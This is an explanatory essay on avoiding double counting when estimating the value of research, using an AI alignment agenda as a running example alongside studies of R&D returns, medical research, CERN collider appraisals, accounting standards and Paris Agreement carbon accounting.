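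The double counting multiplies the result by 1.65 and the missing cost multiplies it by 1.2, so together they almost double it. A funder who required 5 units per $1M would reject the plan if the estimator made either mistake alone, but accept it if the estimator made both.

If the funder has already spent the $2M and can't recover it, the estimator is right to leave out that cost, but must also leave out whatever the field-building grant would achieve without the agenda. If that is 4 units, as in the earlier example of graduates who find work elsewhere, the agenda adds 31.68 units for $10M, or 3.17 per $1M.

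### Why simulation does not help

An estimator who is unsure of the inputs can run a simulation that draws each input from a range of plausible values, calculates the total, and repeats this thousands of times. The average of the results is the estimate, and their spread shows how uncertain it is.

Suppose p is equally likely to be 1% or 3%, and everything else in the running example stays the same.

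| Formula | Total if p is 1% | Total if p is 3% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 25.84 | 45.52 | 35.68 |
| Naive | 41.5 | 76.5 | 59 |

The averages differ by the same 23.32 units as before. Taking more draws would only make the estimate of the naive formula's average more precise. The correct average lies outside the range of the naive results, 41.5 to 76.5, even though that range looks suitably cautious.

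The extra terms in the naive formula are never negative in this example, so they raise the total in every draw. A different kind of simulation would avoid both overlaps by first drawing whether the agenda succeeds and then giving the resulting world a single value. The improvement would come from valuing each world once, which an estimator could also do by hand.

### Research inputs counted twice

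Economists who study corporate research and development (R&D) have measured the effect of a related mistake. They estimate how a firm's output depends on its workers, its equipment and its research capital, which is its accumulated research spending minus an allowance for outdated knowledge. Researchers are counted twice, once as workers and once through their salaries in research spending, unless the economist subtracts them from the workforce. Laboratory equipment can be counted twice in the same way.

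Counting researchers a second time as ordinary workers usually lowers the estimated return to research, because it double counts an input instead of a benefit. Suppose two firms have 100 production workers each, and one also employs 10 researchers and produces 15% more. A correct comparison attributes the whole 15% to research. If an economist instead compares 110 workers with 100, and 10% more workers normally produce 10% more output, only about 5% is attributed to research. That 5% is an "excess" return, the amount the researchers produced beyond what the same number of ordinary workers would have.

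Schankerman (1981), in *The effects of double-counting and expensing on the measured returns to R&D*, studied double counting in US manufacturing after the Second World War. One common method credits research with the growth in output that labour and equipment don't explain. Schankerman found that double counting made estimates of this unexplained growth up to 30% too low. The measured contribution of research was reduced further because firms deducted research as a running cost, like electricity, although it builds up knowledge for later years.

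In *R&D and productivity growth*, Bartelsman, van Leeuwen and colleagues (1996) tested the effect of the correction directly by analysing several hundred Dutch manufacturing firms in each of three years, with and without the double count. They measured the elasticity of value added with respect to research capital (the percentage by which value added rises when research capital rises by 1%).

| Year | Firms | Elasticity with double counting | Elasticity after correction |
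|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 382 | 0.041 | 0.068 |
| 1989 | 436 | 0.026 | 0.059 |
| 1993 | 347 | 0.035 | 0.076 |

The corrected figures are between 1.7 and 2.3 times as high as the uncorrected ones, even though Bartelsman and colleagues could remove only research staff and materials, not equipment, which made up about 10% of research spending. Most of their uncorrected estimates, including a second set based on total output, were statistically indistinguishable from zero, while all the corrected ones were clearly positive. They concluded that research earned a return, but no higher a return than ordinary inputs. A government that mistook the uncorrected figures for the full return could have decided that company research achieved almost nothing.

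*Exploring the Relationship Between R&D and Productivity in French Manufacturing Firms* (Hall and Mairesse, 1995) also found that the correction mattered, and described it as converting an excess return into a total one. The published version adds that this interpretation holds only under certain conditions. *Measuring the Returns to R&D* (Hall, Mairesse and Mohnen, 2009), a survey of the field, lists a corrected return of 27% for the 197 French firms, based on their growth rates. It also lists 78% from comparing their levels of output, but the two methods differ too much for the gap to show the size of the correction.

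The correction doesn't always raise the estimate. In Harhoff's study of 443 German firms, included in the survey by Hall and colleagues, the correction lowered the elasticity from 0.14 to 0.11 when the analysis pooled all firms and years, but raised it from 0.07 to 0.09 when the analysis used only changes within each firm. An earlier French study by Cunéo and Mairesse found a substantial bias in comparisons between firms but little in comparisons of the same firm over time. One likely reason is that a firm whose researchers always make up a tenth of its staff overstates its ordinary workforce by the same proportion every year, so the error doesn't affect the workforce's measured growth rate.

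Other errors can be just as large in the opposite direction. Hall and colleagues report that, in comparisons between French firms, the elasticities fell by half once economists accounted for workers' qualifications. Firms that do more research tend to employ better-qualified people, and the simpler estimates had included some of those people's productivity in the effect of research. Removing only the double count could therefore leave an estimate too high.

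The equivalent mistake in the running example would be to list $3M of researchers' salaries as a separate cost when the $10M agenda grant already pays them. The apparent cost would rise from $12M to $15M, and the value per $1M would fall from 2.97 units to 2.38. An estimator trying to include every cost could easily make this mistake.

### Returns to medical research

The benefits of medical research can overlap. *Models and applications for measuring the impact of health research* (Raftery, Hanney and Greenhalgh, 2016) describes four kinds that economists have valued: savings to the health system, a healthier workforce, commercial development, and the value of better health itself. A drug that prevents heart attacks may produce all four.

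A British study of cardiovascular research by Buxton and colleagues counted health gains separately from wider economic gains. It linked public and charitable research spending between 1975 and 1988 to health gains between 1986 and 2005. The researchers valued each extra year of life in full health at £25,000 and subtracted the net cost of treatment. Savings from avoided illness reduced that cost, so they did not need to be counted again as benefits. The researchers attributed 17% of the health gains to UK research and estimated a return of 9% a year. A similar study of cancer research found a return of 10%.

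Buxton and colleagues then added a separate estimate of 30% a year for the effect of research on the wider economy, which gave a combined return of 39%. More than three-quarters of that comes from the economic estimate. Because the figures are reported separately, someone who doubts the 30% can still use the 9%, and a funder who required a return of 20% would see that the decision depends entirely on the 30%. The two figures would still overlap if the economic estimate included the output of patients who went back to work and the £25,000 also covered their earnings.

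An Australian study of research on five diseases instead added together the value of longer and healthier lives, savings in health spending, avoided productivity losses, and commercial gains. The results ranged from a gain of 509% for cardiovascular research to a loss of 30% for muscular dystrophy. The study based the value of health on what people would pay to avoid illness and death. As in the health surveys discussed earlier, some of those amounts may already include lost income, in which case the productivity figure would count it again.

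The Australian and British studies differed in many other ways, so we can't infer the size of that error from the 509%. The Australian figures are returns on the whole investment, not yearly rates, and they depend on forecasts of health gains in 2040–50. Raftery and colleagues also note that the study ignored the possible extra cost of expensive new treatments.

Medical studies can also credit the same gain to more than one funder. An American study of 28 clinical trials in neurology estimated a return of 46% a year, based on the eight trials with enough data. It attributed every change in a treatment's use after a trial to that trial. If the funders of the earlier laboratory research also credited those changes to their own work, adding the two estimates would count the same patients twice.

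An estimator can also overcorrect. A Canadian study that found a 21% annual return on cardiovascular research calculated the health gains from individual treatments that research had produced. It then counted only 70% of those gains, to allow for causes other than research. Raftery and colleagues questioned this step because the list of treatments already excluded gains with other causes. If they are right, the study subtracted those gains twice, and its estimate of the health gains should have been about 43% larger.

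## How did the cost-benefit studies of CERN's colliders separate byproducts?

Economists who studied the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) separated its byproducts by identifying who gains from each one and counting only that group's extra gain. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, built the LHC to study the forces between particles by colliding protons. In 2012 physicists used it to discover the Higgs boson. Nobody knows whether the discovery will ever have a practical use, but the project has trained thousands of young researchers, produced free software and taught its suppliers new skills.

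In *Forecasting the Socio-Economic Impact of the Large Hadron Collider*, Florio, Forte and Sirtori (2016) faced much the same problem as someone estimating the value of an alignment agenda. The main result was uncertain, and the byproducts were easy to count more than once.

### The equation and its entries

The net present value of a project is its benefits minus its costs, with each year's amounts discounted to a common date. For the LHC, Florio and colleagues used

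NPV = Σ [(SC + TE + HC + CU) − (K + LS + LO + O)] ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ + EXV,

where the sum runs over the years t and r is a discount rate of 3%. The benefits are papers (SC), technology (TE), training (HC) and culture (CU). The costs are capital (K), scientists' labour (LS), other labour (LO) and operations (O). EXV is existence value, the amount people would pay simply to know that the discoveries happen.

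| Entry | What it measures | € billion |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Outside scientists' use of LHC papers | 0.3 |
| Training | Extra pay over trainees' careers | 5.5 |
| Technology | Suppliers' extra profits and software users' savings | 5.4 |
| Culture | Public interest in visits, news and websites | 2.1 |
| Existence value | Willingness to pay for discovery itself | 3.2 |
| Total benefits | | 16.4 |
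| Total cost, 1993–2025 | | 13.5 |
| Net present value | | 2.9 |

The technology figure comes from an earlier version, *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the Large Hadron Collider to 2025 and beyond* (Florio, Forte and Sirtori, 2015). The rounded entries sum to slightly more than the total. The net value was negative in less than 9% of 10,000 simulation draws.

The net value is smaller than three of the five benefits. If the table counted €3 billion of benefits twice, the corrected net value would be negative, so the result depends heavily on the accounting rules.

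### Papers and salaries

Florio and colleagues left out both the value of the papers that LHC scientists wrote and those scientists' salaries. They assumed that a paper is worth what it costs to produce, which is mainly the scientists' time, because scientific papers have no useful market price. The same amount would then appear as both a benefit and a cost, and cancel out.

The studies counted papers by outside scientists that cite LHC papers, and valued each by the salaries paid for the time spent on it. Including smaller amounts for citations and downloads, the total was €277 million, or about 2% of the LHC's cost.

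Cancelling equal amounts from benefits and costs leaves the net value unchanged but changes the ratio between them. Without the salaries, the ratio is 16.4 ÷ 13.5, or about 1.21. If the salaries came to €5 billion, including them on both sides would give 21.4 ÷ 18.5, or about 1.16. Two studies of the same project could therefore report different ratios even if they used the same estimates.

The treatment of outsiders' papers looks inconsistent with this rule. Outside scientists' salaries are also a cost to somebody, so by the same reasoning the value of their papers should cancel against those salaries. The error is at most €277 million, about a tenth of the net value.

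Schopper (2015), who led CERN for most of the 1980s, objected to valuing papers by labour cost in *Some remarks concerning the Cost/Benefit Analysis applied to LHC at CERN*. He argued that the value of a scientific result has no connection with the time spent on it. Citations are not a reliable guide either. One laboratory did well in a comparison because other scientists often cited one of its results that was wrong, while Peter Higgs's paper went almost uncited for years. Schopper also thought the estimate that papers supplied less than 2% of the benefits was a drastic understatement, since knowledge was the main purpose of the LHC.

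Florio and colleagues had said they were valuing only the direct benefit of publishing to scientists, not what the papers contain. That answers the charge of understatement, but the rule still doesn't distinguish good research from bad. If LHC scientists had spent 30 years writing worthless papers, the value assigned to the papers would still have cancelled out their salaries.

### The salary premium

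For trainees, Florio and colleagues counted only the extra pay that people would earn because they had worked at the LHC. They estimated that about 36,800 students and postdoctoral researchers would work there between 1993 and 2025. In a survey of 384 current and former trainees, those who already had jobs elsewhere estimated the pay premium at 9.3% on average. The economists added 2.5 percentage points because some trainees had moved into better-paid sectors, for a total of 11.8%.

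Over a 40-year career, the premium is worth about €150,000 per trainee in present value. If the economists had counted whole salaries instead, the training benefit would have been about €52 billion, nearly four times the cost of the collider. Most of that would have been pay the trainees would have earned anyway.

The 11.8% premium is still uncertain because it rests on trainees' beliefs about their own pay. Florio and colleagues acknowledged that they would ideally have compared former trainees with similar people who had not worked at the LHC. Offer and Lahav (2023), in *The Social Value of Dark Energy*, noted that CERN may select people who would have earned more anyway, which would make some or all of the benefit spurious. A true premium of about 5.6% would reduce the LHC's net value to zero if every other entry stayed the same.

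Offer and Lahav also pointed out that higher pay is a private benefit. It measures a benefit to society only if wages reflect what the work is worth to society, and they doubted this for some highly paid jobs in finance and defence.

### Software for outside users

The LHC's own scientists use its software constantly, but Florio and colleagues counted only its value to people outside the project. This matches the distinction between a tool's outside value and its pathway value.

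The economists valued two programs, one of which was ROOT, which analyses large amounts of data. ROOT had about 25,000 users outside physics in 2013, mostly in finance. The economists assumed that each saved around €1,500 a year by not buying a commercial equivalent. The alternatives ranged from the statistical software R, which is free, to a product costing €17,000 a year. Someone who would otherwise have used R may have saved little.

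The other program, GEANT4, simulates particles passing through matter. Medical researchers, for example, use it to study how radiation damages DNA. By 2013 it had cost about €35 million to produce. The economists identified about 50 research centres, space agencies and companies that used it routinely. They treated each centre that had not helped to develop GEANT4 as saving the full production cost. For each of the 38 that had helped, they used the centre's share of the development cost, about €0.46 million.

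On those figures, 12 centres would save €420 million and the other 38 would save €17.5 million. The economists then extended the estimate to 2025, giving few details of their method, and got €2.8 billion, which is 80 times what GEANT4 had cost by 2013.

A figure this large makes sense only if many centres would each have built their own version. This seems unlikely, because 38 of them had already cooperated on the real one. If the centres could have shared a replacement, the estimate counts one saving many times.

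If a single replacement had cost €35 million, and the LHC's total includes the full €2.8 billion, correcting this entry would reduce the net value from €2.9 billion to about €0.14 billion. That correction is probably too severe, because development continued after 2013, the centres would have had to wait for a replacement, and the estimate leaves out many hospitals that use GEANT4. But even if a replacement had cost €500 million, the correction would remove most of the net value, and AI agents have since made software cheaper to replace.

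### Suppliers, wages and transfers

CERN's suppliers earned profits on their LHC contracts, but Florio and colleagues did not count those profits as a benefit. They assumed the firms had no idle capacity, so without the LHC they would have used the same staff and machines for other customers. The study treated the contract payments as part of the LHC's cost.

The studies did count the extra profit that suppliers later made from other customers because of what they had learned. Earlier surveys of CERN suppliers suggested that €100 of high-technology orders led to about €300 of additional sales. At an average profit margin of 13.1%, those sales produce about €39 of profit. In total, this benefit comes to roughly €2 billion.

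If the economists had counted the suppliers' extra sales instead of their profit, the entry would have been about €16 billion, more than the cost of the LHC. As with the extra crops in Harberger's example, that would have ignored the cost of producing the goods. Even the €2 billion in profit is somewhat too high in this respect, because the profit margin does not deduct wear on the suppliers' equipment.

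The estimate may also miss some long-term gains. Schopper described a sheet-iron furniture maker that learned to work to very fine tolerances and became a major producer of waveguides (metal channels for radio waves).

The gains to suppliers and the trainees' premium could overlap, since some former trainees work for companies that deal with CERN. If a supplier hires a former trainee, pays a higher salary and still makes more profit, an analyst can add the extra salary to the extra profit. They are separate parts of one gain, because profit is what remains after paying wages. Harberger could likewise add the water charges to the part of the land value that remained after deducting those charges.

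An overlap is more likely with ROOT, because the €1,500 is a saving before wages. If a bank saves €1,500 a year because an employee knows how to use ROOT, and pays that employee €500 more as a result, the total gain is €1,500, of which the bank keeps €1,000 and the employee gets €500. But the software entry would include the full €1,500, and if the employee trained at the LHC, the training entry would include the €500 again. In their general framework, Florio and colleagues allow analysts to combine extra profits, avoided costs and willingness to pay when valuing this kind of spillover, provided they take care not to double count.

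The economists also avoided counting costs twice. CERN's budget included money it gave to the international teams that run the LHC's experiments, so the economists subtracted those contributions from the teams' spending. They also left out interest and taxes, which move money between people without using up resources.

### Discoveries with no known use

Florio and colleagues assigned zero value to any unknown future uses of LHC discoveries. They thought this probably understated the benefits, but saw no way to estimate the probability or value of uses that nobody had imagined. Offer and Lahav were less sure that zero was a cautious estimate, since some uses of a discovery can be harmful. They wrote that survivors of a nuclear war might regret that anyone had split the atom.

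Existence value was meant to cover a separate benefit, the satisfaction of knowing more about nature. To estimate it, the economists surveyed 1,027 students in Italy, Spain, France and Britain. Each student read a one-page summary of the LHC and said whether they would contribute nothing, €0.50, €1 or €2 a year for 30 years. About 73% were willing to pay something. The economists applied the result to people with a degree or similar qualification and assumed that everyone else would pay nothing.

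A student who offered €2 may well have been hoping for new medicines or sources of energy. Florio and colleagues accepted that the answers might mix existence value with hoped-for uses. Their total counts any such hopes only once, as existence value, because its separate entry for future uses is zero. A later analyst who replaced the zero with an estimate and kept the €3.2 billion would count them twice.

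The culture entry, which values the time people spend on LHC news, websites and visits, is a more immediate concern. Some students may have offered money because they enjoy following the discoveries, in which case both entries include the same enjoyment. A survey could reduce this problem by asking people what they would pay if they never read or heard about the results, although many would find that hard to imagine.

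### Who pays for the rest of CERN?

The LHC shares administrators, technicians, buildings and older accelerators with the rest of CERN. Florio and colleagues assigned it only 10% of CERN's general administrative and technical costs, reasoning that CERN would have paid most of them even without the LHC. They found the LHC's net value stayed positive until that share reached 75%.

Schopper objected that charging 75% of the shared costs to the LHC would add several billion euros to its cost. The uncertainty about overheads would then be about as large as the net value. The economists' result supports this. If raising the LHC's share by 65 percentage points uses up the €2.9 billion net value, the shared costs come to about €4.5 billion, and charging all of them to the LHC would make its net value about −€1.1 billion.

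The low share is reasonable for deciding whether CERN should have built the LHC, since costs that CERN would have paid anyway don't affect that decision. But if economists evaluated every CERN project this way, most of the overheads would be missing from every estimate, and the projects' combined net value would be too high. Someone judging CERN as a whole should count the overheads once. Schopper suggested that evaluating the whole organisation might be more sensible.

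The LHC also uses the tunnel of an earlier collider, LEP. According to Schopper, LEP needed a tunnel of only 20 to 22 km, but CERN made it 27 km long so that it could later hold a proton collider. A study of LEP could reasonably have counted that later use as a benefit, while a study of the LHC could reasonably treat the tunnel as free because CERN had already paid for it. But adding the two net values would count the tunnel's usefulness to the LHC twice, once as a benefit of LEP and once in the LHC's net value.

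### The Future Circular Collider

CERN is considering a much larger collider, with a tunnel about 91 km long. CERN's *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* (2025) compares building the collider's first stage with a scenario where the LHC closes around 2040 and no new collider replaces it. The assessment covers 2024 to 2064. An initial version counted only benefits from what CERN calls "core benefit pathways", and CERN reports that benefits exceed costs even on its most conservative assumptions.

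Some of the accounting differs from that used for the LHC. CERN counts the labour of the international research teams as a cost instead of cancelling it against the value of their papers. This makes the cost of the science visible, but an estimator who does the same must also count the papers as a benefit, or the total will be too low. CERN also adds about €342 million for the climate effects of building and running the machine.

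CERN cites a lifetime salary premium of 2–10% for training, which is entirely below the 11.8% in the LHC study. The LHC would just break even at a premium of 5.6%, and about half of CERN's range is below that.

CERN lists GEANT4 and several other free programs as benefits to society, but says their value is hard to estimate because records of who uses them are poor. It recommends tracking installations and how often other software packages include these programs. Better records would help, but they would not show whether users could have shared a replacement.

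The most useful change is that CERN treats the public's willingness to pay as a complementary analysis and compares it directly with the cost of the project. It found that people in the countries likely to contribute valued the collider at more than its total cost. Their answers may also reflect the value of medicines, training or interesting news, but this doesn't cause double counting because the answers aren't added to the other benefits.

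CERN says it included only costs and benefits that it could convert into money. It also describes benefits that are harder to price, such as soft skills and international cooperation. Schopper had made a similar point about the LHC, since CERN's founders wanted the laboratory to bring nations together as well as to do physics. Listing such benefits beside the total lets readers consider them without assuming they are worth nothing.

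### What an alignment estimate can borrow

The economists valued the practical uses of the LHC's discoveries at zero, which avoids both branch overlap and pathway overlap. The byproducts can't already be part of that value, and their contribution to a discovery can't be counted again. The economists could therefore add the byproducts in every world. An alignment estimate cannot set the value of its main result at zero.

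Doing the same in the running example would leave the agenda with only its byproducts. If these are worth 16 units whether or not the agenda succeeds, its expected value would fall from 35.68 units to 16. The rival plan, which has no byproducts, would fall from 45 units to zero. The funder would then choose the agenda, although the rival is better.

Valuing future uses of the LHC's results at zero was less harmful because the question was whether the collider's benefits exceeded its costs. If they did without those uses, giving the uses a positive value would only strengthen the case. But a funder choosing between alignment agendas needs to know how their main results compare. CERN warns against using its indicators to choose between research projects because they do not capture the value of the scientific mission.

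Cancelling papers against salaries is also a mistake once the estimate includes a value for the main result. Salaries on an alignment agenda pay partly for its chance of success, which is already in pV. Suppose $3M of the $10M grant pays salaries, and an estimator cancels this against the agenda's papers. The cost of the two grants appears to fall from $12M to $9M, and the result rises from 2.97 to 3.96 units per $1M. This counts the researchers' work twice, once to cancel their salaries and once in the agenda's chance of success.

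A survey of what the public would pay for alignment research would raise a similar problem. Most people would presumably pay because they want AI systems to be safe, and V already measures that benefit. The survey could be used to check the estimate, as a similar survey is for the new collider, but its result should not be added to pV.

The salary premium is also a poor measure of what alignment training is worth. Lena, the trainee in the earlier example, might earn less at the testing body than in her old software job. Her premium would then be negative even if her research was very valuable. A graduate who used the same training to get a highly paid job unrelated to alignment would have a large positive premium. Lena's value to alignment has to come from an estimate of what her research adds, however uncertain that estimate is.

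The rules about payments are easier to apply to alignment research. If the agenda spends $1M on computing, the supplier's ordinary profit on that contract is not a benefit of the research. If the agenda passes $500,000 of its grant to a university group, the estimator should count that money in only one of the two budgets.

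## Which accounting rules prevent double counting?

An estimator who follows seven rules will get 35.68 units for the running example instead of 59:

1. Value each complete outcome once, and give no separate value to the steps that lead to it.
2. Give every benefit one line, which names its user, its branch and its route to value.
3. Test each line by deleting it, and keep it only if the total changes by that amount.
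4. Count costs across the same people and organisations as benefits.
5. When two budgets share a result, record one total and a matching deduction.
6. Tell the people who estimate V and p, in writing, what each figure includes.
7. List benefits that nobody can put a figure on outside the total.

Each rule can also cause errors, often by leading a careless estimator to remove real value.

### Whole outcomes instead of steps

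To value whole outcomes, the estimator lists the ways the agenda could end, checks that no two could happen together and that their probabilities sum to one, and gives each a single value. The estimator then adds no value for the tool and the concept as steps towards success, because pV already includes their contribution to it.

In *The Green Book*, the UK Treasury applies the same principle to a railway extension with three projects: refurbishing a station, building track and installing signals. Officials choosing a signalling system should not credit it with the benefits of the whole railway, or even a share of them, because the town gets better transport only if all three parts work together. Similarly, if the agenda needs a software library, a funder could compare ways of getting one without deciding how many of the 1,000 units to credit to it.

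This rule prevents pathway overlap, which accounts for 15 of the 23.32 excess units. The rule causes errors when the list of outcomes is too short. Suppose the agenda also has a 5% chance of a partial success worth 100 units, which the estimator had treated as failure. Listing it separately lowers the probability of failure from 98% to 93% and raises the expected value by 0.05 × (100 − 16) = 4.2 units, to 39.88. An estimator who added 0.05 × 100 = 5 units would still be counting the 16 units of failure byproducts in those worlds.

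### One line for each benefit

A good entry specifies the user, the branch (whether the agenda succeeds or fails) and the route to value, as in "Outside groups test their models faster, if the agenda fails." "Better research infrastructure" is too vague. Two entries that match on all three points probably describe the same benefit, but entries that match on only two may describe separate ones. For example, a government testing body could gain from the tool and, separately, from the concept.

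*The Green Book* sorts benefits by who receives them: the public body making the proposal, other public bodies, households, businesses, or other organisations such as charities. Florio and colleagues also start from the beneficiaries, but note that the categories overlap, since employees are also taxpayers and small farmers may eat what they grow. In the running example, someone who trained on the agenda might later use its tool at a testing body. The estimator has to decide whether to count that work on the line for the researchers or the one for the tool.

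The route by which gains reach people matters because people pass gains on to each other, as farms do when they pay water charges out of their gains from irrigation. If a company gains 2 units from the tool and passes 0.5 of them to its customers, the estimate should list 1.5 for the company and 0.5 for the customers. Listing 2 for the company would count the 0.5 twice.

A list of possible users can also tempt people to invent a benefit for each one. An empty category is a perfectly good answer.

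### Deleting a line to test it

The third rule is easy to misapply. To test a line, the estimator assumes its benefit never happens, leaves the other lines unchanged, and calculates how much value the world would lose. The line can add only that amount to the total.

Suppose an estimate includes an entry of 5 units because the tool makes success more likely. The success line already assumes a 2% chance of success, and the test holds that line fixed, so the entry adds no further value and the estimator deletes it. The same test cuts the entry for the tool's outside users from 5 units to 4.9, because V already covers their gains in the 2% of cases where the agenda succeeds.

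If an estimator instead imagines a world without the tool, the total falls by 9.92 units. That figure is correct, but it seems to justify both entries for the tool, because the success line also falls.

The estimator must also delete duplicates one at a time. Each of the two 8-unit entries for researchers looks worthless while the other remains, so someone who tested both against the original list would delete both and lose 7.84 units of real value. After deleting one, the estimator should test the other again.

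When two lines overlap only partially, the estimator removes only the shared part. Suppose an estimate credits the agenda with 6 units for its former researchers' later work and the field-building programme with 5, and 3 units are counted in both because they come from people on both lists. The true total is 6 + 5 − 3 = 8. Deleting the agenda's line would lose only 3 units, so the estimator cuts it from 6 to 3. Deleting the programme's line would then lose all 5 of its units, so it stays at 5, and the two lines sum to 8.

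### Matching costs to benefits

An Inter-American Development Bank blog post on pitfalls in cost-benefit analysis recommends counting the total cost to society, not just the funder's share. A funder may still want to know the return on its own money. The formula for this in *The Green Book* subtracts the costs that fall on others from the benefits, then divides the result by the public sector's own cost.

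Suppose a university contributes staff time worth $3M to the agenda, and $1M spent elsewhere would typically produce 2 units. The contribution then has an opportunity cost of 6 units.

| Treatment of the university's $3M | Calculation | Units per $1M |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 35.68 ÷ 12 | 2.97 |
| Add it to the cost | 35.68 ÷ 15 | 2.38 |
| Subtract its opportunity cost from the benefits | (35.68 − 6) ÷ 12 | 2.47 |

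The second result is the return on the money from all contributors, and the third is the return on the funder's money alone. The first result overstates both.

An estimator looking for missing costs can also count one twice. The 8 units for researchers already exclude the 3 units that their employers could have achieved with the salary money, so those salaries should not be counted again as a cost. Similarly, if the estimator records $1M when an agenda buys computers, and then $200,000 a year for wear over five years, the total is $2M for $1M of computers. *The Green Book* avoids this by leaving depreciation out of the economic appraisal.

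### Subtracting a byproduct from the cost

Company accountants sometimes treat a byproduct as a reduction in cost instead of an extra benefit. *International Accounting Standard 2 Inventories* (IAS 2), issued by the International Accounting Standards Board, covers the valuation of goods that a company holds for sale. It describes the usual method for minor byproducts, which is to value them at their net realisable value (the expected selling price minus the costs of finishing and selling them) and deduct this from the cost of the main product.

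Suppose a sawmill spends $1,000 turning logs into planks and sawdust. It can sell the sawdust for $30 after spending $10 on bagging and delivery, so the sawdust's net realisable value is $20. The company subtracts that $20 from the $1,000 and records the planks' cost as $980. It doesn't also add the $20 to the planks' value.

A funder could do the same with research. At 2 units per $1M, the 15.68 units of byproducts in the running example are worth $7.84M. Subtracting this from the $12M cost leaves a net cost of $4.16M for the 20 units of expected success. The net value is the same either way:

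35.68 − (12 × 2) = 20 − (4.16 × 2) = 11.68 units.

But if the estimator subtracts the byproducts from the cost and also counts them as benefits, the result is 35.68 ÷ 4.16 = 8.58 units per $1M, almost three times the correct 2.97.

The comparison with sawdust is limited. The method suits byproducts that are worth little compared with the main product, but byproducts supply about 44% of the agenda's expected value. Sawdust also has a market price, which a research concept lacks. Finally, a sawmill produces sawdust whenever it produces planks, whereas the 15.68 units cover only the cases where the agenda fails.

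For larger joint products whose costs a company can't identify separately, the IASB requires the company to divide the costs on a "rational and consistent" basis, such as relative sales value. Dividing the $12M by expected value would assign $6.73M to success and $5.27M to the byproducts. Each part would then return exactly 2.97 units per $1M, because the estimator set its cost in proportion to its value. This method may be adequate for accounting, but it can't show a funder whether the byproducts are worth what they cost to produce.

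### Products made together

Environmental analysts face this problem when one process makes several products. They use life cycle assessment to add up a product's environmental effects from raw materials to disposal, and need to know how much of a shared process to include. ISO 14044, the international standard for these studies, has a stepwise procedure, which Weidema (2026), in *Co-product handling*, describes as a way to isolate one product from the others. The order of preference is:

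1. Avoid dividing the effects, either by separating the process into parts or by widening the study to include what the other products do.
2. If that is impossible, divide the effects according to physical relationships.
3. If that is also impossible, use some other relationship, such as the products' prices.

An annex to ISO's *Environmental management* (2020) explains how widening a study works. Suppose a plant burns fuel to produce both heat and electricity, and emits 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If the electricity replaces power that would have caused 40 tonnes of emissions elsewhere, the analyst subtracts those 40 tonnes and attributes the remaining 60 to the heat. A funder who subtracts the avoided cost of a software tool from the cost of a research agenda does much the same.

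The method depends on knowing what the second product replaces. ISO acknowledges that different assumptions about this can significantly change the results, and that the method is difficult to use when the product can't be made another way. A new research concept often has no obvious substitute, so the method is more promising for tools.

Dividing by physical relationships works when the producer can vary the products independently. ISO's example is a chemical reaction that yields three related products, whose proportions the manufacturer controls by changing the mix of ingredients. A research team can also vary some of its agenda's outputs. If dropping the tool would save $1M and leave the training unaffected, the tool costs $1M, and the funder can compare that with the 9.92 units the tool adds. The team would find it harder to drop the concept and keep the research that led to it.

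Even a formal order of preference can be disputed. BSI (2020), the British standards body, published the annex with a warning from the UK committee that readers could interpret it as contradicting the order in the main standard. ISO acknowledges that methods of dividing effects reflect value choices, intentionally or not. In *Avoiding "system expansion"?*, De Saxcé (2015) argues that dividing jointly made products is inherently normative and can give misleading results.

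People estimating the value of research can also adopt the preference for avoiding division, but they lack an important check. An environmental analyst can verify that the materials and energy entering a process equal those leaving it. Value doesn't have to balance in this way, because a concept can be worth far more or far less than the effort that went into it.

### Results that two budgets share

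When two budgets include the same result, whoever adds their totals has to subtract the amount counted twice. If the agenda and the field-building programme each report 8 units for the same researchers, their combined account needs a third line of −8. If they instead report their counterfactual values of 4 and 6 units, the deduction is 2, because together they achieve only 8.

The deduction can also pass from one project to the next. Under ISO's method for recycling, a manufacturer may receive an environmental credit because its material will later replace new material. The credit must then be counted as a burden on the next product made from the recycled material. Similarly, the corrected estimate for the two grants includes 2.94 units for other people's use of the concept. If all of that value came through one other team, and the same funder had already counted it in that team's chance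 of success, the funder should subtract 2.94 units from the team's estimate.

Under the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, each country sets its own emissions target and can buy emission cuts made elsewhere to help meet it. Without an accounting rule, the seller and the buyer could both count the same cut. Under the rules countries adopted in the UN climate body's *Matters relating to Article 6 of the Paris Agreement* (UNFCCC, 2021), the seller adds the traded amount to its emissions balance and the buyer subtracts the amount it uses, which is called a "corresponding adjustment". Climate Focus' *Corresponding Adjustments* explains that a country that authorises such a transfer must make the adjustment to its own accounts.

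Suppose two countries each emitted 100 million tonnes until the seller cut its emissions by 10 million and sold the cut to the buyer.

| Millions of tonnes | Seller | Buyer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual emissions | 90 | 100 | 190 |
| Reported if both count the cut | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Reported with a corresponding adjustment | 100 | 90 | 190 |

Someone has to check that both sides apply the rule. The UNFCCC secretariat reported in *Implementation of the guidance on cooperative approaches referred to in Article 6* (2025) that it had not finished its automatic check for inconsistencies and lacked the resources to complete its central reporting platform. According to Carbon Market Watch's *A tick the box exercise?* (2026), all five expert reviews published by April 2026 found inconsistencies in countries' reports, and reviewers could not enforce corrections. Carbon Pulse's *Pitfalls in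 Article 6.2 reporting* (2026) described the same pattern in June.

Carbon Market Watch campaigns for stricter rules, and many of the problems it describes are countries' failures to explain things, such as how trading helps them meet their climate goals. The reviews therefore don't show that countries had counted the same emissions cuts twice. But late reporting makes double counting harder to detect, and Carbon Market Watch found that countries can delay publishing information about a trade by up to two years. Two research funders who report in different years could easily miss an overlap for the same reason.

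Double counting is harder for research funders to prevent than for countries. Countries estimate their emissions separately from any trades, so the adjusted figures have a total to match. Nobody has a separate measure of the value of alignment research, so the deduction is an estimate. The buyer of an emission cut also takes over the seller's claim to it, but two funders can both truthfully say that a researcher would not have entered the field without them.

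One person should keep the combined account. If each organisation deducts the other's claim from its own report, both will report zero.

### Written definitions

An estimator could send the experts a short note before asking for any numbers:

- p is the probability that the agenda reaches its goal, given both grants, the planned staff, and any tools or concepts the team produces.
- V is the value of the world in which the agenda succeeds, including everyone's later use of the tool, the researchers' skills and the concept, minus the value of the world with neither grant.

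*The Green Book* similarly tells officials to state a proposal's assumptions and make sure that decision-makers agree with them. It recommends narrowing down options in workshops where participants have to explain the evidence and assumptions behind their views, so that they don't rely on assumptions they haven't noticed.

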